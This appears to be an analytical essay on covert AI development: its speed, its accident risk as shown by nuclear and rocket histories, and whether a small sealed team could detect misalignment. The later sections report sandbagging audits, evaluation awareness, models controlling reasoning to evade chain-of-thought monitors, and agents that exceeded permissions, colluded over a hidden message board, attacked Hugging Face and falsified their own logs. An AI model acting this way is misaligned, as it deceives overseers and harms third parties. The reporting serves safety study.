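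Feedback from users is easier to replace in some fields than in others. Software can check whether a program runs or a formal proof is valid, so a model can practise coding and proving theorems without customers. Developers would find it harder to imitate the odd requests and messy circumstances in which real users discover faults. Kokotajlo concedes that developers would find it difficult to train AGI in secret if it required learning from millions of customer interactions, though he expects that it won't.

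### What happened when OpenAI compartmentalized

AI companies already compartmentalize some of their work. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal rules (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The changes accelerated after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

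OpenAI called its approach "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could access only the projects they were specifically cleared for, and internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved a connection. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

Some OpenAI staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Under such a rule, someone who needs one fact about a project must get clearance for all of it or do without. OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also mentions friction among staff and the company's statement that it was not responding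 to any specific breach.

All four articles draw on the same newspaper report, so they are one piece of evidence about how some employees felt. OpenAI did finish o1, so tenting did not stop the project, but nobody has published a measurement of how the rules affected the company's research output or its safety staff. If safety researchers lacked clearance for a model, they would have had the same difficulty as Soviet units that could not question the people whose work they received. No public account establishes whether this happened.

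### A worked estimate

A simple formula can show how these losses might combine:

speed = (staff share)^0.3 × (compute share)^0.5 × (1 − time lost to secrecy rules)

The hidden project's shares are relative to an open project that would finish the same work in 12 months. Both exponents are assumptions, set below one because doubling the staff or the chips usually less than doubles the pace of research. The compute exponent of 0.5 is the one Gan assumes.

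Suppose the hidden project has a fifth of the staff and a tenth of the compute. Its speed is 0.2^0.3 × 0.1^0.5, or about 0.195, of the open project's, so it needs 61.5 months even if secrecy rules take no time. The table shows how much time the rules might add, using Harrison's two figures for the burden of secrecy, 3.1 per cent for three American government departments and 34 per cent for the Lithuanian KGB. It also varies the compute exponent.

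| Compute exponent | No time lost | 3.1% lost | 34% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 months | 40 months | 59 months |
| 0.5 | 61.5 months | 63.5 months | 93 months |
| 0.7 | 97 months | 101 months | 148 months |

In this model, shortages of staff and compute slow the project more than secrecy rules do. The shortages make the project take about five times as long in the middle row of the table, while even rules as burdensome as the KGB's lengthen it by only about half. The rules would have to take up 68 per cent of everyone's time to slow the project as much as the shortage of compute alone does.

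Neither percentage measures lost research time, so they only indicate a possible range. The formula also leaves out missed discoveries, which Szilard considered the largest loss at the Manhattan Project. On the other hand, the formula would be too pessimistic if AI could do the work of the missing staff. If copies of a model replaced all of them without using extra compute, the project in the middle row would take about 38 months, still more than three times as long as the open project.

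At the 3 per cent monthly risk of discovery used earlier, a 12-month project would have about a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden to the end. A 61.5-month project would have about a 15 per cent chance, and a 93-month project about a 6 per cent chance.

### Published models of covert projects

Writers who have modelled covert AI projects reach very different figures, largely because they time different tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the slowest estimate. Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, supposes that inspectors find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that China uses the rest to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI) and gain a decisive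 advantage. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), each side in the scenario itself is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

The worked formula gives a similar answer, about 159 months or 13 years, for a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute and a fifth of the staff. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the formula's 12-month starting point is invented and 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would be a larger share of any single company's compute.

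The Plan A estimate also assumes that other developers hold back new algorithms. Hamamoto says the plan favours progress through bigger data centres because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. Without such an agreement, a hidden project would have more new ideas to copy. Even under the agreement, a hidden project might speed up over time. Alexander warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that academic hardware might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

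The AI Futures Project says that its analysis is substantially uncertain and that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research as well as chips, but still lists covert state-backed projects in member countries among the threats that could make the treaty fail.

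Gan models a country that is six months behind the leader and races to catch up. Its progress each month is:

*a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *φ* + *δ* × gap

The first part is the follower's own research. It starts at a rate *a*, grows as the country acquires more compute, and rises with *φ*, the help that researchers get from their own AI. The second part is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower. It closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap every month, about 11 per cent in Gan's example.

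In Gan's scenario, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if they have equal compute. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from data on real countries.

Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade are compatible because the two projects have different goals. Gan's follower only has to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and it makes most of its early progress by copying, while Plan A's covert project has to go well beyond anything the open world has built. The centrifuge teams and the Soviet biologists differed in the same way, which suggests that a hidden AI project could follow others fairly quickly but would struggle to overtake them.

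### If an entrenched AI controls the networks and chips

An entrenched AI could deny a hidden project most of what makes catching up easy. It could stop publishing its methods and alter or withhold papers by others. The project's builders could not train their model on the entrenched AI's answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did with ChatGPT's, because their questions would reveal what they were doing. They also could not use the best online AI systems to write their code.

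Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Without diffusion, and with his other numbers unchanged, the follower would need about 20 months instead of 12 to close the six-month gap. This assumes its compute still doubles every six months. If the entrenched AI also prevented the follower from getting more chips, closing the gap would take about 39 months. A hidden team would probably start much more than six months behind.

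The builders would still have any papers and open-weight models they had saved offline. Copies made before the entrenched AI took control would be the most trustworthy, since it might have tampered with later downloads. But the saved models would age while the entrenched AI could keep improving, and the builders could not easily replace failed chips.

They would also have far less hardware than the hidden project in Plan A, which has government backing and a year to prepare. Hamamoto reports that Plan A's inspectors aim to account for every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents costing roughly $18 million. An entrenched AI that could read sales records and electricity bills might search at least as thoroughly, although it could miss some hardware, such as old machines that never connect to a network.

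If the builders stayed just under that limit and tried to repeat a 12-month project that had used a tenth of the world's compute, they would have one ten-thousandth of its chips. By the worked formula, the project would take them 100 years even with a full staff. The formula is unreliable so far from ordinary conditions, but the team clearly could not repeat a frontier training run. It would have to adapt a model it already had or find a method that needs far less compute. If the entrenched AI learned of such a method, it could use the method too, with many more chips.

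## How have secrecy and haste caused accidents?

A secret project with few people and little time might also have more accidents. The best evidence comes from nuclear and military programmes, where several serious accidents happened after someone withheld a warning or refused to wait.

Secrecy clearly contributed to some of these accidents. It is much harder to establish that secret programmes have more accidents than open ones, because open industries have made most of the same mistakes. There is stronger evidence that secrecy delays learning from accidents.

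### Workers who did not know the danger

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated uranium-235 for a bomb, and the Army told most of the staff there nothing about how a bomb worked. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* how this secrecy nearly led to disaster.

Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, but the results kept coming out wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos. When he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution, he asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and they saw no reason not to.

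When enough uranium-235 collects in one place, neutrons released by splitting atoms split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Army officers knew roughly how much a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction in a water solution needs only about a hundredth as much. He says the plant would have blown up, which is probably an exaggeration, but the radiation could have killed everyone nearby.

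Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes on both sides of the same wall. The remedy was to spread out the boxes and add neutron-absorbing cadmium to the solutions.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then did their own calculations and redesigned the plant, which they could not have done with a list of rules alone.

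Feynman told this story for laughs decades later. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms only that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. But the danger was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at one of Oak Ridge's plants and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. By then the plant had specialists who understood the hazard, so explaining it did not prevent every accident.

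Feynman also saw secrecy slow the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months and invented a way to correct errors without restarting a calculation. But Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the work, so secrecy probably explains only part of the difference.

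### What Chernobyl's operators were missing

The Soviet Union built its first RBMK, a large power reactor cooled by boiling water, near Leningrad. The design was dangerous because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water boiled, the nuclear reaction could speed up and boil still more. Operators restrained the reaction with control rods, and the effect of steam grew stronger as they withdrew more rods.

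On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant disconnected the wrong generator when taking one offline for repairs, and the reactor shut down. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs what followed, mostly from memoirs. A by-product that absorbs neutrons built up in the core and made it hard to restart. To avoid losing electricity output, the operators broke the rules and withdrew nearly all the control rods. One part of the core restarted and overheated while the rest stayed almost inactive. A fuel channel burst, and the plant released radioactive material without warning the people nearby.

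The plant belonged to the secretive ministry that also made nuclear weapons, and the ministry investigated the accident itself. The Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl and Kursk, but its staff could not take part in the inquiry or read its findings. A trainee from Chernobyl who came to the control room the next day could not read the log, because the director had forbidden showing it to Ministry of Power employees. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

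Some of the lessons did reach other plants. Yusov and colleagues report that the operating rules now required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core. But Chernobyl's operators thought this minimum served to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that its main purpose was to limit the dangerous effect of steam, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The colonel at Oak Ridge had first proposed treating his staff the same way, by giving them rules without explaining them.

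On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test with less than the required reserve of control rods in the core. They had planned to run it at 700 megawatts or more, but the reactor's power fell and they could not raise it back to that level, so they went ahead at about 200. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods, which took 18 seconds to insert fully, began to enter the core. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The IAEA report concludes that this was probably a decisive factor in the explosion.

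Secrecy does not explain why the rods still had this fault, because engineers had discovered it at another RBMK plant in 1983 and the chief designer had informed the other plants. He promised to correct it but made no changes, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The IAEA's advisers also blame weak regulation, pressure to produce electricity, and the operators' decision to change the test on the spot. They think independent review would surely have revealed the design faults, but we cannot know whether openness about the Leningrad accident would have been enough.

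When Soviet experts presented their account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna in August 1986, they did not disclose the control rod fault and blamed mainly the operators. An IAEA analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* was already certain that human error was the cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the Soviet emphasis on operator error while trying to reassure the public in their own countries.

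However, the Soviet experts had released enough data for foreign scientists to make their own calculations. Some found that steam alone could not easily account for the power surge and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed the fault in 1987. The Soviet Union had started modifying its reactors by then, so the foreign scientists mainly corrected the public explanation. Still, they had identified the problem within about a year, using incomplete data.

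### Two calculations by closed groups

A closed group can also have an accident because all its members rely on the same mistaken assumption. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuels nuclear fusion, and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute little. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing more tritium. The historian Richard Rhodes reports in *Dark Sun* (1995) that the Los Alamos group responsible for measuring the lithium reactions had used a technique that missed the lithium-7 reaction.

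Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. The size of the explosion contributed to the harm, as did the commanders' decision to go ahead with the test although the winds were becoming less favourable.

Secrecy limited who could catch the error, because physicists without clearance could not examine the design. But they might also have missed it, since faulty measurements can go unnoticed for years in open science too.

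Los Alamos scientists had handled an earlier and far more frightening question better. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a fellow project physicist, soon concluded that it could not. The project's scientists returned to the problem during the war, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

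They compared the energy that fusion would add to the heated air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so the physicists deliberately assumed an extremely high rate. Even then, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at temperatures that the bombs being considered could not produce in a large enough volume of air. The physicists had also left out an effect that would have increased the energy losses.

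This check was serious, but less thorough than one would want when a mistake could have ended life on Earth. The report describes its argument as complicated and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and calls further work highly desirable. Everyone who checked the argument before the first test worked within the secret project, so no independent critic could look for an overlooked way the air might burn.

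The difference in method helps explain why the atmospheric calculation held up and the Castle Bravo prediction did not. The Castle Bravo prediction was reliable only if the designers had included every important reaction. The atmospheric calculation assumed the worst where nitrogen's behavior was unknown, so a mistaken measurement was less likely to overturn it.

A hidden AI team could partly make up for its lack of critics in the same way. It could assume its model had the worst possible goals and keep the model on computers with no outside connection, where it could do little harm. But this would not be enough for a counter-AI, because its builders would eventually have to let it act in the world.

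### A deadline at Baikonur

Haste caused the Soviet rocket disaster of October 1960 more directly than secrecy did. Engineers at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces, wanted to launch it before 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

On 23 October, the fuelled rocket developed a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks before making repairs, but that would have delayed the launch by weeks. The propellants were also so corrosive that the rocket could not stay fuelled for more than a few days. The managers decided to repair it with the tanks full, and Nedelin sat nearby to watch.

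The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, the crew reset a switch that controlled the sequence of operations. Because the rocket's batteries were already connected, this started the second-stage engine. Its flame burned into the full tanks below. Estimates of the number killed, including Nedelin, range from about 75 to more than 120. Many of them had no need to be near the rocket.

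The haste saved no time, because the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not describe the disaster until 1989. Secrecy also kept journalists and independent inspectors from questioning the schedule beforehand. But Nedelin could see that the repairs were dangerous, and his rank made it hard for anyone to overrule him.

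A hidden AI team that paused for two months to correct a fault would run about a 6 per cent risk of discovery during the pause, based on the 3 per cent monthly risk used earlier. That risk is worth taking if the fault could make the AI misaligned, but a frightened team might still refuse to pause.

### Accidents that officials denied

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Civilian doctors did not know about the leak and at first mistook some cases for pneumonia. They recognised anthrax only after the pathologist Faina Abramova examined a victim about eight days later. Antibiotics work much better before severe symptoms appear, and some victims fell ill weeks after the leak, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives.

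The authorities then distributed antibiotics and vaccines but blamed infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, while Abramova and a colleague quietly kept tissue samples and notes. In the 1980s the American biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible. He changed his mind after investigating in Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

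The Soviet government had kept an earlier accident secret for even longer. On 29 September 1957, the cooling system failed on a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, a plutonium plant beside a closed city in the Urals, and the waste exploded. People now call this the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the closed city was not on maps. The government moved more than 10,000 people from the contaminated area without telling them the real reason. It moved about 1,000 within two weeks, but many others stayed for months, and some for more than a year. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only in 1989.

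Less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a British plant that made plutonium for bombs. Despite military secrecy, the British government acknowledged the fire and within days banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, which reduced the public's exposure to radioactive iodine. But it kept the full inquiry report secret for thirty years, so outside experts could not study the causes properly.

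### Do open industries do any better?

Open industries have repeated most of these mistakes. In 1999 workers at a civilian plant in Tokaimura, Japan, used buckets to pour enriched uranium solution into a tank and started a chain reaction that killed two of them. Their employer had not taught them properly about the hazard, even though it was not secret.

Like the lessons of Leningrad, those of a 1977 incident in the United States did not reach other plants. A valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged it to warn its other customers, but the company did not. In 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, and part of the reactor's core melted.

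In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this sort of failure "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing or understanding what others know, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Information gets lost as it moves between specialists, or as managers condense it for their superiors.

Her main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the booster contractor had argued against launching. Their managers overruled them, and the officials with the final say never heard about the argument. NASA had also seen seal damage on earlier flights and gradually accepted it. Formal secrecy would add to such problems because it stops people from bypassing official channels to ask a colleague.

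The political scientist Scott Sagan shows how the two kinds of secrecy can combine. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched declassified records for accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots had started moving nuclear-armed fighters towards take-off before an officer stopped them.

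Sagan argues that military organisations learned too little from such incidents, because the people who might be blamed often controlled the reports and secrecy kept outsiders from challenging their accounts. However, no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That may be because the safeguards worked, but we cannot tell from Sagan's records of near misses how much was luck.

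The cases above do not show that secrecy raises the accident rate, because none of them compares secret and open facilities with similar technology, budgets and deadlines. Such a comparison would also require counting accidents per year of operation and knowing about every accident on both sides. A review published by Los Alamos in 2000 counted 22 accidental chain reactions in plants that processed nuclear material, including 13 in the Soviet Union and Russia and seven in the United States. These totals do not settle the question either, because most of the plants in both countries made material for weapons in secret, and the totals are not adjusted for how much work each country did.

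Even a careful comparison of secret and open plants would be uncertain because the numbers are small. Suppose both kinds of plant operated for the same number of years with the same true risk, and had six serious accidents between them. The secret plants would have at least four of the six about 34 per cent of the time by chance. Successful concealment also keeps some cases out of the record, as it does with covert weapons programmes, and famous disasters attract more attention than years of safe operation.

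The American nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island faster than the Soviet one did. A presidential commission published its findings seven months after the accident, including how a warning was never sent. American power companies then set up an institute to share their operating experience. Soviet officials could read about the accident too, but the IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons before Chernobyl. A hidden AI team could also learn from other people's accidents if it chose to, but it would have to investigate its own without outside help, and it could not safely warn anyone else.

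## Could a small, sealed and hurried team tell whether its AI is aligned?

When a team tests its AI for misalignment, the AI may behave well only because it recognises the test. The engineers at Oak Ridge and Chernobyl did not have this problem, because uranium behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

A small, sealed team could probably find many of its AI's faults, but it could not be confident of finding a goal the AI was hiding. The leading AI companies could not be confident of this in late 2026 either, even though they had far more staff and invited outsiders to examine their AIs. Secrecy and haste make the problem worse by limiting who can examine the AI and how long they have.

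### Kokotajlo's argument

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects a company that has built AGI to keep it in an internal silo for some months. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether it was aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on.

He thinks the company would tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. But the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each could leak.

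The small group would face very hard decisions. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, staff propose retraining the system so that they can monitor its thoughts. Retraining would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful. Nobody is sure it would work, and the system already seems to be behaving well. He compares such debates to the wartime question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but expects "fewer calculations and more speculation".

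Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. The AI might be pretending, or the leaders might not want to believe they had taken a huge risk. He lists five types of misalignment, each of which a small team could miss for a different reason (the reasons in the last column are not his).

| Type | What is wrong | Why a small team might miss it |
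|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI has goals nobody intended and lacks some that its makers did intend | It may hide them |
| 2 | It has the right goals but will lose them when circumstances change | The change does not happen during testing |
| 3 | It has learned a slightly different concept from its makers' concept | The difference matters only in unusual cases |
| 4 | It has the intended goals, but they have harmful effects nobody foresaw | The testers compare the AI with its goals and do not question the goals |
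| 5 | It has the intended goals, but its makers were selfish or reckless | The testers may share their leaders' faults |

Kokotajlo also gives the rough probabilities he would assign if forced to guess. He puts 35 per cent on "Type 0", 15 per cent each on types 1 and 2, 5 per cent each on types 3, 4 and 5, and 15 per cent on "Type 6". These add up to 95 per cent, and his list contains no Type 0 or Type 6. If Type 6 means full alignment, he thinks some kind of misalignment is about five times as likely, but we can't tell which kind he considers most likely.

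Kokotajlo thinks hurried development will produce at least a few faults that the AI tries to hide, and that a small group will fail to notice them. The argument depends on both claims, but only the second is about secrecy. If training usually gives an AI the goals its makers intended, a secret project could turn out well even with poor checks. If no existing method can reveal a well-hidden goal, an open project would miss it too. Secrecy matters most if hidden goals are common and a larger group would find them.

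### How developers look for misalignment

The simplest method is to put the model in a situation where a misaligned system might misbehave and see what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes such a test. It uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

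Interpretability researchers instead examine the model's internal numbers while it runs, looking for patterns that go with, say, deception. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise such a pattern. Probes require access to the weights, which a hidden team would have.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that advanced models usually write out before they answer, or have another model read it. These steps can reveal a motive that the model's actions do not. For example, a model that fails a test on purpose can look the same from outside as one that lacks the ability to pass it.

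An alignment audit combines several of these methods in an open-ended search. Researchers can test the auditors by hiding a fault in a model and asking them to find it.

### A blind audit

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an experiment of this kind with people from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two other organisations. "Sandbagging" means doing worse on a test than one can. A misaligned AI might do this to seem harmless, though sandbagging isn't the same as having a hidden goal.

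A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test. The other three were harmless, although two of those had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It did not know how the red team had made the models, but it had their weights, their test results and a weaker model known to be harmless.

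In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and use probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and it recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but they had raised false alarms and the team did not trust them.

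The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought out its real ability, and the team changed its verdict. The team also stopped suspecting one harmless model, but it wrongly stopped suspecting the other sandbagger too. It ended with two correct judgements out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

Lack of time explains part of this. The team never trained one of the models, and it trained none of them on two of the tests. Taylor and colleagues think that with that training the team would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another harmless model, though some of the false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

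The red team designed its models to fool the blue team, so a fault that arises by accident might be easier to find. The experiment is also too small to give a reliable detection rate, because it involved only one blue team and, counting a practice round, ten models.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues reported that they had trained a hidden objective into a model and that three of four teams had found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

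A hidden team would have its model's weights and know how it had trained the model, which would give it an advantage over most outside auditors. But if the team started from an open-weight model, someone else would have chosen most of the training data, and the team might know little more than the blue team did about where the model's goals came from.

### Models that recognise tests

By late 2026, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test, had made good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that OpenAI invited to test Astra for deception and sabotage, found such awareness in about half of its samples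 at the highest reasoning setting.

Other developers have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. It also describes evaluation awareness in another model, Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting mentions underestimates how often a model recognizes a test.

Tests still provide some evidence even when models can recognise them. In the coding simulation, Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was slightly larger. Astra therefore probably didn't behave better just because it recognised tests, unless it often recognised them without mentioning it in its reasoning.

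Written reasoning has also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra wrote less of it than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra also had more control over what it wrote. In one set of tests, models had to solve problems while following an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

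This is worrying because a model that can write about a desk while answering a question about something else might also be able to leave out a motive. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI also told the model to secretly sabotage the company's systems. A monitor that could see everything the model wrote and did, and was set to flag anything suspicious, caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice has to limit false alarms, and it sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

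Researchers had expected this method to weaken. A mid-2025 paper co-written by Pachocki called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer work for its present purpose. OpenAI makes a weaker claim in its *Safety overview* (2026), which says the results show the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

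A hidden team might be slightly better off here than a leading company because it would probably work with an older open-weight model. If OpenAI's models are typical, older models have less control over their written reasoning. The advantage would disappear as the team made its model more capable.

### What outsiders found

The UK AISI tested Astra differently from OpenAI and got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task, in some cases inventing identities to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked targets outside its task in only 2 of 500 runs.

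Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation, so it is unclear whether the model would do the same in reality. The same doubt applies to the runs in which it behaved well. OpenAI had warned that its perfect score covered only two planted systems and one kind of challenge. The UK AISI's result, which OpenAI published in its own report, showed that the warning was justified.

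In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each developer may already have known about some of these faults, so we can't tell how many were new discoveries. The exchange does show that two competitors can examine each other's models without publishing their weights.

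It is easier to separate what outsiders found from what insiders knew in the case of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on the ExploitGym benchmark and had meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the problems were impossible because they involved software flaws that could not be exploited, which the benchmark's makers had not realised. Agents working on those problems found they could leave one another messages in a system that supplied software packages, and some of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

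OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

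Once OpenAI knew, its staff worked out a lot by themselves. They found the message board and described it publicly on 5 August. They also found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the hardest 22 per cent. They concluded that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible.

OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents had joined the attack.

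The investigators' most important contribution was to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check. Media accounts had commonly said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board.

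Developers can deal with stolen answers by storing them more securely, but these agents were trying to make cheating look legitimate, and some altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, so a team that trusted its logs could have reached the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI might have discovered all this later, since its own investigation was still under way and its report drew partly on the outsiders' work. The outsiders were not completely independent. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, although they say the report notes every important redaction. They admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could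 take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

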